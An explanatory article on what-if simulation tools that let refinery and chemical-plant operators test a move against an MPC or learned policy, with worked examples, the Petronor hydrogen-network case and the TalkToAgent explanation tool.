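# What-if tools for plant operators: testing a move against the controller's model before making it

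## The operator, the controller and the model between them

A what-if tool is software that simulates a move on an industrial plant before an operator makes it. The operator of a refinery or chemical unit enters a change, such as opening a steam valve by a few percent, and the tool calculates how temperatures, levels and flows would respond. These tools are mainly used in plants where an automatic controller already chooses most of the valve positions. There the operator can compare their own move with the one the controller has planned. The controller plans its moves using a model of the plant, and the what-if tool often runs on the same model.

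### The work in the control room

Operators in such plants mostly supervise. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, describe the job based on visits to more than five refineries. Operators watch the state of the plant, adjust control settings, carry out planned work such as shutting down a compressor for maintenance, and find and correct faults. On a catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline and other light products, they can view about a thousand sensor readings and write to a few hundred points.

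Operators do not move most valves directly. The lowest layer of automation consists of simple control loops, each of which ties one measurement to one valve. The loop opens or closes the valve until the measurement matches its setpoint, the value it should have. A person can enter the setpoint, but in many continuous processes an optimising layer computes it and passes it down to the loop, as *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

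The loops run on the plant's distributed control system, which carries out commands without checking whether they make sense. Krebsbach and Musliner give the example of an operator who types 99 instead of 9 for a valve opening. Even if the operator corrects the mistake instantly, hundreds of pounds of extra material have already passed through the valve. The upset can last for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

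Simple loops also don't coordinate with one another. Operators historically kept many variables in balance by hand, as Control Global's *Reimagine the advanced process control paradigm* points out, and more advanced controllers now do part of that work.

### A steam-heated vessel

Suppose steam heats a vessel whose contents are at 80 °C and should not exceed 90 °C. The steam valve is the manipulated variable, which the controller can set directly. The temperature is the controlled variable, which can be changed only by moving the valve. The 90 °C limit is a constraint, a bound that the controller's plan must stay within.

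A plant model is a set of equations, or a trained network, that predicts how the plant responds to moves and disturbances. For the vessel, two numbers are enough. Each extra 1% of steam valve eventually adds 2 °C (engineers call this the gain), and the time constant is 10 minutes. The time constant describes the pace of the response. After one time constant about 63% of the eventual change has come through, and after three about 95%. If the valve opens by Δu percent and stays there, the predicted rise after t minutes is

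ΔT(t) = 2 × Δu × (1 − e^(−t/10)).

So a 1% opening gives about 1.3 °C after 10 minutes, 1.9 °C after half an hour, and 2 °C in the end.

This vessel is more profitable at higher temperatures, so the controller aims for 89 °C, which is 1 °C below the limit and 9 °C above the present temperature. The model predicts a rise of 2 °C for each percent the valve opens, so the controller plans to open it by 4.5%. The operator would rather try the alternative, meaning the operator's own choice of move, which here is to open the valve by 2%. By the same model, the temperature would then settle at 84 °C.

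### Where each controller keeps its model

The vessel's controller uses model predictive control, or MPC. In each cycle, it starts from the plant's current state, uses the plant model to find the best sequence of future moves within the constraints, and makes the first move. It then takes new measurements and repeats the process.

In industry this usually happens in two stages, which *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2022) describes. The first stage calculates where the plant should settle, using a linear program, an optimisation in which every cost and limit is a straight-line function of the moves. Each manipulated variable has a cost per unit of movement, and the program finds the moves with the lowest total cost that keep every controlled variable inside its range. The predicted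 change in a controlled variable is the sum of each move multiplied by its gain. The second stage plans a path to the settling point that avoids abrupt valve movements.

The first stage is nearly trivial for the vessel. Extra steam has a negative cost, because heat earns money, so the program raises Δu until 2 × Δu reaches 9, which gives a move of 4.5%. A real second stage might spread that move over several steps, but the example uses one.

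The controller treats limits on manipulated variables as hard and never plans beyond them. Limits on controlled variables are soft, so when no combination of moves can satisfy them all, the controller gives up those ranked less important first, as Elnawawi and colleagues explain.

A learned policy, by contrast, is a rule that chooses a move based on the plant's state. A computer develops this rule through reinforcement learning. It tries many moves, scores the results with a reward function, and shifts towards the moves that score well. Detailed process models can stand in for the real plant during this training, although *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) warns that such models are often too complex to generate large amounts of data.

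An ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has run a reinforcement-learning policy for more than four years. The policy controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Before 2022, operators adjusted two valves there about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa. The team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. Engineers then checked the policy's behaviour and sent it back for more training if its moves were hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The policy got direct control of the valves only after that trial.

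Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control. This is the vendor's own figure, and a comparison with people working two valves by hand is little evidence of how the policy would do against a good MPC. In the same announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. So the policy learned how the plant behaves from the simulator and what to aim for from the reward function.

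A what-if tool can use the model that an MPC consults at every cycle, along with the predicted path of each variable. A learned policy in service can turn readings into valve positions without predicting anything, so to see where its move would lead, someone needs the simulator that trained it or a new one. This issue may soon arise in more control rooms. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's main control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026.

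### Accept, tighten, override or take over

The vessel's operator can simply accept the planned +4.5% and let the controller open the valve.

The operator can instead tighten a limit in the controller, for example by lowering the temperature limit from 90 °C to 85 °C. The controller still aims for one degree below the limit, so it will plan for 84 °C and open the valve by 2%. This makes the operator's move without the controller working against it, and operators do it often. They call it clamping. In *Switching off*, Boder recalls a refinery whose optimiser had been idle for quite a while because the operators had gradually clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, leaving it no room to optimise anything. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

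The effect of a clamp is easy to foresee in a vessel with one valve, but it may not be in a large unit. Elnawawi and colleagues write that each wrongly clamped variable can use up one of the controller's degrees of freedom, and that the controller may then adjust variables nobody wanted it to touch, such as the feed rate. In their two-variable illustration, one extra limit reverses the direction of a planned move. People also forget to remove clamps, since conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal. Bad habits are not the only cause of these problems. According to *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*, clamping manipulated variables to prevent poor control action is usually a sign of a design fault, or of a poor or missing piece of the model.

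An override is more direct. The operator imposes a move, here +2% on the steam valve, while the controller keeps running the rest of the plant or resumes afterwards. Operators sometimes get the same result indirectly, by changing a setpoint. Krebsbach and Musliner describe a cracker that lost half its combustion air when a blower failed. The temperature fell, so the control loop added hot catalyst, as it would for any fall in temperature. With too little air, this made things worse. The official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would stop adding catalyst. To do this, an operator has to understand the controller as well as the plant.

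As a last resort, the operator can take over by switching the controller off and running the plant by hand or on the simple loops. According to Boder, operators on most sites have the final say on this, and with a large controller they tend to switch off the whole thing rather than isolate the part causing trouble. A few sites let operators do little more than switch the controller on or off, which prevents clamping but leaves a takeover as almost the only way to disagree with the controller. At Yokkaichi, operators can stop the policy and return to conventional control, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic protective actions) stay active whichever is running.

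Richard McCormick, a systems integrator quoted in Hebert's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012), says operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move a valve once the MPC has been doing it for them. That makes it harder for them to take over from the controller, which may also have left the plant close to several limits at once, with little room for error if something has already gone wrong.

### Why a sound move can look wrong

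Ranjan and Kaisare write in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* that an MPC's moves can be non-intuitive to the operator even when they are correct. The size of the controller explains much of this. The one on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia has 64 controlled variables and 44 manipulated and feedforward variables (the feedforward ones are disturbances that the controller measures but cannot move). Elnawawi and colleagues count over 400 trends that someone might have to look through when the controller behaves oddly.

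A controller may cut the feed rate because of a limit on a column several steps downstream. The operator sees the cut at once but has to search for the limit. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, report that plant staff often go through large static tables to answer questions like "why is the LP cutting feed rate?", where LP stands for linear program. A single disturbance or a minor shift in one limit can change which constraints matter, and therefore the whole control strategy, from one cycle to the next. Operators who find no satisfactory answer may switch off the entire controller.

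The other thing that puzzles operators is where the controller runs the plant. The most profitable operating point usually lies at some of the plant's limits. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) calls a constraint active when the plant should run exactly at it for the best economic result. The paper also disputes that tracking such limits requires a model, since simple switching logic can often do it. A linear program reaches them because its solution always lies where constraints meet.

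Operators, unlike the controller, keep what McCormick calls a safety cushion, and they find it very hard to hold a unit against five or ten limits at once. Boder compares the controller to cruise control set at 69 mph on a 70 mph road. A driver has been at 69 mph before, but if every shift has kept the vessel at around 84 °C, the operators don't know from experience how it behaves at 89 °C.

The operator's suspicion is sometimes right, but a faulty move and a clever one can look much the same to the operator. Ranjan and Kaisare note that an MPC's moves can be completely inappropriate during failures and disturbances, and that plants occasionally run in conditions the controller's designers never considered. The designers may have left out a constraint, or the plant may have changed since engineers fitted the model, which adds to model error, the difference between what the model predicts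 and what the plant does.

For six months, operators at Yokkaichi reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered them by hand. During its first 35 days in direct control, operators still telephoned their managers several times to ask whether they could stop it, because, as one of the staff recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. For at least some of them, six months of seeing its recommendations had not been enough to understand the reasons behind them. Nobody took over in the end, and the plant's staff now say that people can learn from watching the policy.

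## What a what-if query computes

A what-if query simulates the plant from its present state, replacing one or more of the controller's planned moves with moves the operator names. At the vessel, the operator might ask what would happen if the steam valve opened by 2% instead of the planned 4.5%. The tool runs the plant model once with each opening so the operator can compare the results.

To set up the simulation, someone has to specify five things:

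- the starting state, which covers every temperature, flow and composition in the model, including those that no instrument measures
- the replaced move, meaning which valve or setpoint changes, by how much and when
- the expected disturbances, such as a colder feed, which affect the plant although neither the operator nor the controller chose them
- the length of the simulation
- the quantities to report

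Someone also has to decide who controls the plant after the replaced move. For now, the valve simply stays at its new opening.

### Two paths for the vessel

Suppose the vessel has been steady at 80 °C, nobody expects a disturbance, and the simulation reports the temperature over one hour. The vessel has a gain of 2 °C per percent and a time constant of 10 minutes. After 10 minutes, the controller's move has raised the temperature by 2 × 4.5 × 0.632, or 5.7 °C, and the operator's alternative has raised it by 2 × 2 × 0.632, or 2.5 °C.

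| Minutes after the move | Controller's move (+4.5%) | Operator's alternative (+2%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 °C | 80.0 °C | 0 °C |
| 10 | 85.7 °C | 82.5 °C | 3.2 °C |
| 20 | 87.8 °C | 83.5 °C | 4.3 °C |
| 30 | 88.6 °C | 83.8 °C | 4.8 °C |
| 60 | 89.0 °C | 84.0 °C | 5.0 °C |

If the simulation stopped after 10 minutes, the operator would see the controller's move bring the vessel to 85.7 °C, well below the 90 °C limit. A longer run would show the temperature ending up only 1 °C below the limit. The choice of quantities to report can also mislead. This vessel earns more when it is hotter, so the smaller opening reduces earnings in exchange for an extra 5 °C of margin. A tool that reported only temperature would hide that loss.

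Now suppose a warmer feed eventually adds 2 °C, whatever the valve does. The two paths settle at 91 °C and 86 °C. They are still 5 °C apart because the effects of steam and feed add up in this model, but the controller's move now exceeds the limit and the operator's does not. So a query with a wrong assumption about disturbances can give the right difference between two moves and still be wrong about whether one of them exceeds a limit. A real MPC would measure the extra heat and close the valve a little, but a run with a fixed valve leaves out that correction.

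### Forecasts, recommendations and training simulators

A plain forecast shows where the plant is heading under the moves already planned, without replacing any of them. The controller's path in the table is such a forecast, and the query adds the operator's path to it.

An optimiser returns the best move it can find, whereas a what-if tool only evaluates the moves somebody enters, all of which may be poor. Galan, De Prada and colleagues designed a what-if tool for a Spanish refinery and accepted this drawback in return for the tool's versatility (*Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation*, 2021). Operators make many decisions for reasons that an optimiser normally leaves out, such as safety, equipment availability or catalyst condition. They may also find a set of moves that earns about as much as the optimiser's and is easier to carry out.

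A what-if query simulates a particular action from the plant's current situation, so the result is realistic only if the model starts from the same conditions as the plant. Many control-room operators would like a simulation they could consult in this way, according to *Gemelos digitales en la industria de procesos* (de Prada, Galán-Casado and colleagues, 2022). Training simulators use similar models but don't have to match the plant's current state, though the paper points out that they do have to reproduce breakdowns and malfunctions.

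A digital twin differs from an ordinary simulation in two ways: its model is continually updated with measurements from the real plant, and it is used to make decisions while the plant runs. De Prada and colleagues regard the simulators of the Apollo 13 mission in 1970 as the first use of the idea, although NASA only formally defined the term in 2010. They also complain that people now use the term for very different technologies and that marketing exaggerates what is possible.

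A sandbox is a simulation that receives live plant data but cannot send commands to the plant, so an operator can try a bad move there without affecting the real valves.

The technique is older than either term. In 1954 Ziebolz and Paynter proposed predicting a plant's behaviour by building a model of its dynamics, giving the model the same inputs as the plant and running it faster than real time. A model running at sixty times real speed simulates the next hour in a minute. Warner's NASA report, *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, examines a display that repeatedly runs this calculation and shows the operator the predicted response. As in a modern tool, the prediction depends on assumptions about future control inputs and disturbances.

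### Working out where the plant is now

The vessel has a single temperature, which a thermometer measures, but in a large plant, instruments measure only some of the values the model needs. Galan and colleagues designed their tool for the Petronor refinery near Bilbao, which has a network of pipes that distributes hydrogen. De Prada and colleagues report that instruments measure 172 of the 268 flows in the network's steady-state model and only 19 of the 92 gas purities. The missing values have to come from a state estimate, the best current guess of all plant conditions.

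Even for the vessel, a single reading isn't enough. Suppose its temperature was steady until ten minutes ago, nobody has touched the valve since, and the thermometer has shown 82.0, 80.8 and 80.0 °C at five-minute intervals. A colder feed would explain this. If it arrived ten minutes ago, about 63% of its effect has appeared, so the full effect is 2 ÷ 0.632, or 3.2 °C, and another 1.2 °C of cooling is still to come. The controller's move would then take the vessel to 87.8 °C rather than 89 °C, and the operator's to 82.8 °C rather than 84 °C. But a drifting thermometer could produce the same readings, with no further cooling to come.

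Moving horizon estimation is a method for weighing such explanations, and the one that Galan and colleagues use. It takes the measurements from a fixed stretch of recent time, called the window, and looks for the starting state, unmeasured disturbances and model parameters with which the model best reproduces them. As time passes, the window moves forward. "Best" means the lowest value of a cost with three terms. With a single variable of each kind, the cost is

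cost = P(ẑ − z̄)² + QΣ(Δw)² + RΣ(y − yₘ)².

Here ẑ is the new estimate of the state at the start of the window, and z̄ is the previous estimate of that state. Penalising the difference between them retains information from older data. Δw is the change in an unmeasured disturbance from one sample to the next, and penalising it keeps the method from attributing every fluctuation in the readings to a sudden new disturbance. The last term grows as the measurement y and the model's value for the same quantity, yₘ, move further apart. The sums run over the samples in the window. In a real plant, P, Q and R are matrices that weight each variable separately, and the search also has to keep the estimates within set bounds.

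The weights can change the answer noticeably, even when the readings and the plant model stay the same. In the vessel example, suppose the starting temperature is fixed at 82 °C and the disturbance is measured by its eventual effect on the temperature. If Q and R are equal, the method estimates a disturbance of only 1.1 °C and treats much of the observed fall as measurement error. The controller's move then appears to end at 89.9 °C, almost at the limit. If the engineers trust the thermometer more and make R ten times as large as Q, the estimated disturbance grows to 2.7 °C and the same move appears to end at 88.3 °C.

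Setting these weights takes judgement and knowledge of the process. Galan and colleagues found that the purity readings in the refinery's recycle loops, where plants reuse leftover hydrogen, are key to a good estimate. These readings are also the most erratic.

### From plant data to a simulated move

Petronor uses hydrogen mainly to remove sulfur from fuels. Its network connects 18 plants. Fourteen consume hydrogen, two produce it, and two give it off as a by-product of raising the octane number of petrol. Hydrogen is hard to store, and the reactors must always receive more than they consume, because too little shortens the life of their expensive catalysts. Gas that is too impure to reuse is burned in the refinery's furnaces, where it is worth much less than it cost to make.

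The refinery already had an optimiser that calculates the best steady operation every two hours, using averaged measurements, and an MPC that runs every minute and covers the six most important plants. But operators still had to predict how the network would respond to their own moves. Galan and colleagues designed what they call real-time reconciled simulation to help them do this.

The tool first collects recent measurements from the historian, the database that stores the plant's data. These are averages, over five minutes for example, to smooth out noise in individual readings. The tool also needs a first guess at the unknown values. This can come from the refinery's data reconciliation, a separate calculation that adjusts measurements so that they agree with one another and with conservation of mass.

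A solver then starts the estimation by proposing a state for the beginning of the window, along with disturbances and parameters. The simulator runs the model through the window with these values and returns the cost and how it would change if each value changed slightly. The solver uses this to improve its proposal, and the process repeats until the cost stops falling by a useful amount. The simulator then runs the model through the window with the final values, and the state it reaches at the present is the state estimate.

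Once the plant's present state has been estimated, the user enters the future moves, and the simulator runs the model forward from that state. The model combines mass balances with simplified equations for the equipment. In the reactors, hydrogen demand approaches a new level at a rate set by a time constant, as does the vessel's temperature.

De Prada and colleagues warn that if nobody detects a faulty instrument before the estimation, its error spreads to other variables and makes their values wrong too. Galan and colleagues correct instrument readings with offsets from the data reconciliation, rather than searching for faults within their own estimation. This works at Petronor because the refinery already had a data reconciliation system.

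Galan and colleagues tested the estimates by simulating one plant for two hours while changing its hydrogen demand, hydrogen purity, feed rate and other conditions. They compared the estimates with the true values, which they knew from the simulator. The errors varied widely between variables, but most were below 10%, which they consider satisfactory for gas networks of this kind.

This is a fairly easy test because the same simulator was used to generate the data and to interpret them, so there was no model error. Errors on the real plant could well be larger. The test also concerns the estimate of the present, so it gives little evidence of how well the tool forecasts the next two hours. Whether a 10% error is acceptable depends on the variable. On a purity of 77%, it would be nearly 8 percentage points, which could hide a serious problem.

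### Two upsets in the hydrogen network

Galan and colleagues then tried the tool on two simulated upsets. They based the cases on Petronor's plants but altered figures or layouts for confidentiality.

The first case is a single plant that removes sulfur from fuel. Twelve minutes into the simulation, its feed becomes richer in sulfur and the hydrogen demand per cubic metre of feed rises by 15%. The purity of the recycled gas falls below its lower limit of 77%. Possible responses include sending more gas through a membrane that purifies it and bringing in more fresh, high-purity hydrogen.

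Both responses bring the purity back within its limit. They also earn less than doing nothing, because the profit calculation includes the product's value and the cost of hydrogen but no penalty for breaking a limit. An operator who looked only at profit would therefore leave the purity too low.

According to the paper, the membrane is the more cost-effective response by around 47%, but the paper doesn't define that figure. It can't refer to total profit. Galán Prado's chart of this case in *Simulation and Optimization Methods as Decision Support Tools* has a profit axis that runs only from 120,000 to 121,800 euros an hour, so the options differ by at most 1.5%. The 47% presumably compares the profit each response gives up relative to doing nothing. It also depends on illustrative prices, because the real ones are confidential.

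Operators can rarely adjust these membranes from the control room, and at this plant someone has to go out and do it by hand. The query should include the time this takes, because a replaced move includes its timing.

In the second case, a simplified network supplies three plants with hydrogen from two sources. The feed to one plant rises by 5 cubic metres an hour, or 3.2%, and the purity of its recycled gas falls below the 68% limit. Both the local and the network-wide responses give this plant more fresh hydrogen. The local response also reduces the plant's feed, while the network-wide response instead reduces the hydrogen supply to a second plant.

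Both responses restore the purity, but the local one earns clearly less and never reaches the required feed of 160 cubic metres an hour. Much of the difference in earnings comes from the paper's prices, which make a cubic metre of product worth 500 to 670 cubic metres of high-purity hydrogen. At those prices, almost any response that cuts production will look bad. The case shows why an operator might want to look beyond one plant, but it doesn't establish that network-wide responses are better in general, because the result depends on which local response the researchers chose to compare.

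Galan and colleagues write that an operator would rather adjust variables within their own unit and would not consider the effects elsewhere. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They selected the alternatives that they describe as an operator's proposals, and they did not measure any operator's performance. They also tried only two alternatives per case, so a third might have done better than both.

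The calculations averaged 26 seconds per sample for the single plant and 40 seconds for the network, on an ordinary PC. That is fast enough to be useful during upsets that last an hour or two. The models were small, though, with 645 equations for the plant and 1,305 for the network.

De Prada and colleagues report that the live what-if simulation in their digital twin at Petronor covers only three sulfur-removal plants, two hydrogen producers and three of the main pipes that connect them. Every calculation is much larger with a dynamic model than with a steady-state one. Even with this reduced network, the number of units and variables caused problems starting and handling the simulation.

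Keeping the models up to date is another difficulty, listed in the conclusions of *Simulación Predictiva de la red de H2 de una Refinería de Petróleo* (Galán, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2022). Parameters drift, and the plant changes when the refinery adds a unit or a pipe. They also mention difficulty in specifying the degrees of freedom, that is, which variables the user sets and which the model calculates. In a hydrogen network, no flow can change alone, so someone who enters more hydrogen for one plant also has to enter where it comes from, or leave another flow free for the model to calculate.

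Galán Prado writes that industrial tools of this kind may depend heavily on experts, who are often neither on site nor available for long-term maintenance. He expects the network version to suit experienced operators and supervisors, because novices may struggle to construct meaningful alternatives.

### Tools in water and gas control rooms

Some utilities already use what-if simulation in daily operation. SA Water, which supplies more than 1.8 million people in South Australia, runs a live model of its pipe network in its control centre. The utility's modelling engineer, Oras Abbas, says staff copy the live network into a separate program and run several what-if scenarios there, offline (quoted in Barazandeh, 2026, *SA Water is advancing their digital maturity with live water network modelling*, an article from the software's maker, Autodesk). The copy starts from live conditions, but nothing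 staff do in it reaches the real pumps and valves.

The model takes in more than 3,000 live data feeds, and operators can simulate network changes every two hours, according to Inside Water's *How AI and digital twins in water utilities are converging for impact*. When the government needed temporary places for people without a mains connection to collect water during unusually dry conditions, the model helped SA Water find locations with enough pressure and little effect on pumps and storage.

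Abbas says that operators and field crews came to trust the model mainly by using it during real outages, when they saw how closely it matched the network's behavior. Real outages are a better test than Petronor's simulated data because they can show where the model is wrong. But the article gives no error figures, and no numbers to support its claim of fewer supply interruptions.

DNV's *Scenario Manager module* is a similar tool for gas networks. Control-room operators use it to plan hours ahead for changes in weather, unexpected demand or a failed compressor. They can adjust setpoints and forecasts, run several cases at once and compare the results. The module also reports survival time, roughly how long the gas already in the pipes can keep customers supplied after a source fails. George Giannatos of AEMO, the Australian energy market operator, says on DNV's page that running several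 scenarios and choosing between them now takes minutes instead of hours, which operators often didn't have. DNV sells the state estimation and the training simulator as separate modules.

Sometimes an engineer runs the simulation for the operator. *Digital Twins*, a page from the American Water Works Association, describes operators who contact engineers before or during an emergency and ask them to model scenarios. The operators don't have to set up the model themselves, but in an emergency they have to wait for an engineer to do it.

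## Overrides and takeovers: who controls after the first move

In the vessel query so far, the valve opened by 2% and stayed there for an hour. That only happens if the controller is off or cannot move the valve. A running controller would read the temperature at its next cycle and plan again, so the operator's move might last only a minute. The query also has to specify who moves the valve afterwards, and by what rule.

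### Four ways to continue

There are four main cases:

- The operator changes one move, and the controller resumes at its next cycle.
- The operator holds the move for a set period before the controller resumes.
- The operator switches the controller off, and simple control loops or a person run the plant.
- A different control rule runs the plant throughout.

Suppose the vessel starts at 80 °C and its controller runs once a minute. In the first three rows of this table, the operator opens the valve by 2% instead of the planned 4.5%. In the last row, a simple rule opens the valve by 1% every ten minutes while the temperature is below 85 °C.

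| Who controls the valve | After 10 min | After 30 min | After 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller resumes after 1 minute | 85.5 °C | 88.5 °C | 89.0 °C |
| Controller resumes after 30 minutes | 82.5 °C | 83.8 °C | 88.7 °C |
| Controller off, valve stays at +2% | 82.5 °C | 83.8 °C | 84.0 °C |
| Simple rule throughout | 81.3 °C | 84.9 °C | 87.8 °C |

If the controller had made its own move, the vessel would have reached 85.7 °C after 10 minutes and 88.6 °C after 30, so a one-minute override changes almost nothing. For the question "What if I open it by 2%?", the tool can predict 84 °C or 89 °C after an hour, depending on what it assumes about the controller.

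Under the simple rule, the vessel ends up at 88 °C, although an operator might expect it to stop near 85 °C. After 30 minutes the temperature is 84.9 °C, so the rule opens the valve a fourth time while heat from the earlier openings is still arriving. Each move depends on the temperature that the earlier ones produced, which makes the moves hard to enter in advance, so the tool has to run the rule inside the simulation.

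To simulate an hour in which an MPC resumes control and runs every minute, the tool has to solve the controller's optimisation about 60 times, each time from the simulated state. A learned policy takes less computation to simulate because it only has to turn each simulated state into a move.

### Why the controller undoes an override

Qin and Badgwell's 2003 survey of commercial MPC products lists the controllers' objectives in order of importance. The first is to prevent violations of limits. The next is to drive the controlled variables to their most profitable values, and then, if any freedom remains, the manipulated variables to theirs. Avoiding excessive valve movement ranks below these. Nothing on the list protects an operator's move. The controller treats the new valve position as a different starting point, some distance from the target.

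An operator who wants the move to last can take the valve away from the controller. According to Qin and Badgwell, the controller should then treat that valve as a measured disturbance, predicting its effect and using the other valves to compensate. Suppose the controller also ran a feed heater for the vessel. If the operator held the steam valve at +2% to keep the vessel at 84 °C, the controller could turn up the heater to supply the missing 5 °C, and the vessel would reach 89 °C anyway. Lowering the temperature limit would work better here than holding the valve.

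A learned policy can also undo an override, because it computes its next move from the readings that the override produced. How quickly it does so depends on its training, so the practical way to find out is to run the policy in a simulator.

### Asking a learned policy about alternatives

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does this in response to questions in ordinary language. They tested it on a simulation of the quadruple tank, a standard control problem in which two pumps supply four tanks and the two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones. A learned policy sets the pump voltages every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at their setpoints, which change every 800 seconds. Each pump supplies more than one tank, so correcting one level can upset the other. The policy's reward falls with the squared distance of each level from its setpoint, and slightly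 with abrupt changes in voltage.

The tool divides its work among five language-model agents, which run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default. One agent chooses the kind of explanation and its settings, and another describes the resulting graphs. The other three write, check and debug any code the answer requires. Besides asking about alternatives, users can ask which readings most influenced a move, or which parts of the reward the policy is expected to gain and when.

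For an action alternative, the user chooses pump voltages and the period to hold them. In one example, the tool holds pump 1 at 2.5 and pump 2 at 7.5 from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds. Tank 1 then overshoots its setpoint and tank 2 falls short of its own.

A behaviour alternative starts from a word such as "conservative" or "aggressive". The language model translates the word into a number, α, and the tool modifies the policy's actions with a smoothing formula:

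new(t) = new(t−1) + α × (old(t) − new(t−1)).

Here old(t) is the policy's original action at step t, and new(t) is its replacement. The new actions change more gradually than the original ones when α is between 0 and 1, and react more strongly when α is above 1. For "opposite" behaviour, the tool uses new(t) = old(0) + α × (old(t) − old(0)) with a negative α, because the first formula could make the values grow without limit.

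With α = 0.3, the first formula changes the controller's 4.5% valve opening for the vessel to 1.4% at the first step, 2.3% at the second and 3.0% at the third. The valve still approaches 4.5%, and the vessel still ends up at 89 °C. An operator who asks for more conservative control may well want a larger margin below the limit, but this version only reaches the same temperature more slowly. With α = 1.5, the valve opens by 6.8%, falls back to 3.4%, then rises to 5.1%, swinging around the original value. An operator who asks for "aggressive" control may not mean this either.

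For a policy alternative, the language model writes a new control rule as code. One question is about an on-off rule that sets each pump to 8.0 when its tank's error is negative and to 1.0 otherwise. Under this rule, tank 1 drops sharply below its setpoint and tank 2 overshoots.

The on-off rule may have been an unusually poor one. At the moment Kim and colleagues examined, the learned policy set pump 1 mainly by the error in tank 2 and pump 2 mainly by the error in tank 1, while the on-off rule pairs them the other way round. The rule's poor result is therefore weak evidence about on-off control in general.

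In all these examples, the alternative runs from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds (ten steps), and then the original policy resumes. So even the policy alternative amounts to a move held for a period. The on-off run converges with the original one afterwards, though it overshoots more and settles more slowly. Comparing two control rules properly would require simulating each through several setpoint changes, but 200 seconds is only a quarter of the time between changes.

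Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions to test whether the tool could identify the kind of explanation a user wanted: 20 each about influential readings, expected rewards, action alternatives and behaviour alternatives, and 10 about policy alternatives. GPT-4.1 did best of the four models tested, classifying 97.5% correctly when its instructions included a few labelled examples. The smallest model classified 85.0% correctly without examples. Most errors came from behaviour questions such as "keep the same action", which another part of the tool could also have handled. GPT-4.1 also correctly extracted all the settings, such as times and voltages. These results are good, but they only measure whether the tool understood the question, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves.

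They tested the code-writing separately with ten requests for new policies, repeated seven times, allowing up to ten attempts at each. The debugging agent clearly reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures. Without it, the tool often repeated the same programming error. Some programs ran but did the wrong thing, for example by failing to keep a pump at its maximum whenever a level was low. The checking agent caught such cases, but it is also a language model, and a program could count as a success without passing any stricter check.

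In one example, the level in tank 1 shows an inverse response at around 4,000 seconds, moving away from its new setpoint before approaching it. The user asks why the policy doesn't do the opposite for a while to prevent this. In the main text, Kim and colleagues report that the opposite actions immediately reduced the inverse response in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2, so control got worse overall. The tool's own answer, printed in the supplement, instead describes both levels moving much further from their setpoints and the inverse response getting stronger. In both accounts, the alternative was worse overall, but they can't both be right about the first effect on tank 1. The wording of an answer can vary from run to run, as Kim and colleagues note, while the simulated curves are reproducible, so an operator would do better to check the curves.

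No operators took part in the study, so it can't show whether the tool's answers would help them. The tool also needs a simulation model of the process, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not always be available. It rejects requests for MPC or for PID control (proportional-integral-derivative, the usual calculation in simple control loops). That is a serious gap for anyone considering a takeover, because many plants would fall back on PID loops.

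### Freezing the valve at 89 °C

Suppose the vessel has reached 89 °C, the plant model is correct, and the operator asks what would happen if they switched the controller off. The simplest simulation holds the valve at its current position. With no disturbance, the temperature stays at 89 °C throughout the simulation, and the takeover looks safe.

Now suppose that a warmer feed, worth 2 °C in the end, arrives just after the controller goes off. The temperature after t minutes is

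T(t) = 89 + 2 × (1 − e^(−t/10)).

The temperature crosses 90 °C when e^(−t/10) falls to one half, after 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 minutes, and settles at 91 °C. The controller would have cancelled this disturbance by closing the valve by 1%. Both simulations use the same correct model, and the first looks safe only because it includes no change in the feed.

The operator can prepare for the takeover by cutting the steam by 1% and letting the vessel settle at 87 °C, which takes about half an hour. The same feed change then raises the temperature to 89 °C at most. To stop the controller from reversing the cut in the meantime, the operator can lower the controller's temperature limit from 90 °C to 88 °C. The plant earns less while the vessel is cooler.

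Past temperatures understate the disturbances to simulate, because the controller has been cancelling them. If the feed would regularly warm and cool the vessel by 2 °C without control, the temperature trend may look almost flat while the valve moves by about 1% in each direction to compensate. An engineer can multiply those valve movements by the gain to estimate the size of the disturbances, and then use that estimate in the takeover simulation.

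A takeover simulation needs more than the controller's own assumption about disturbances. Most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed compare each new measurement with the model's prediction and add the difference to all later predictions, which in effect assumes that the current disturbance will stay constant. This is less of a problem while the controller is running, because it updates the difference at every cycle. In an hour-long takeover simulation, the assumption made at the start stays in place throughout.

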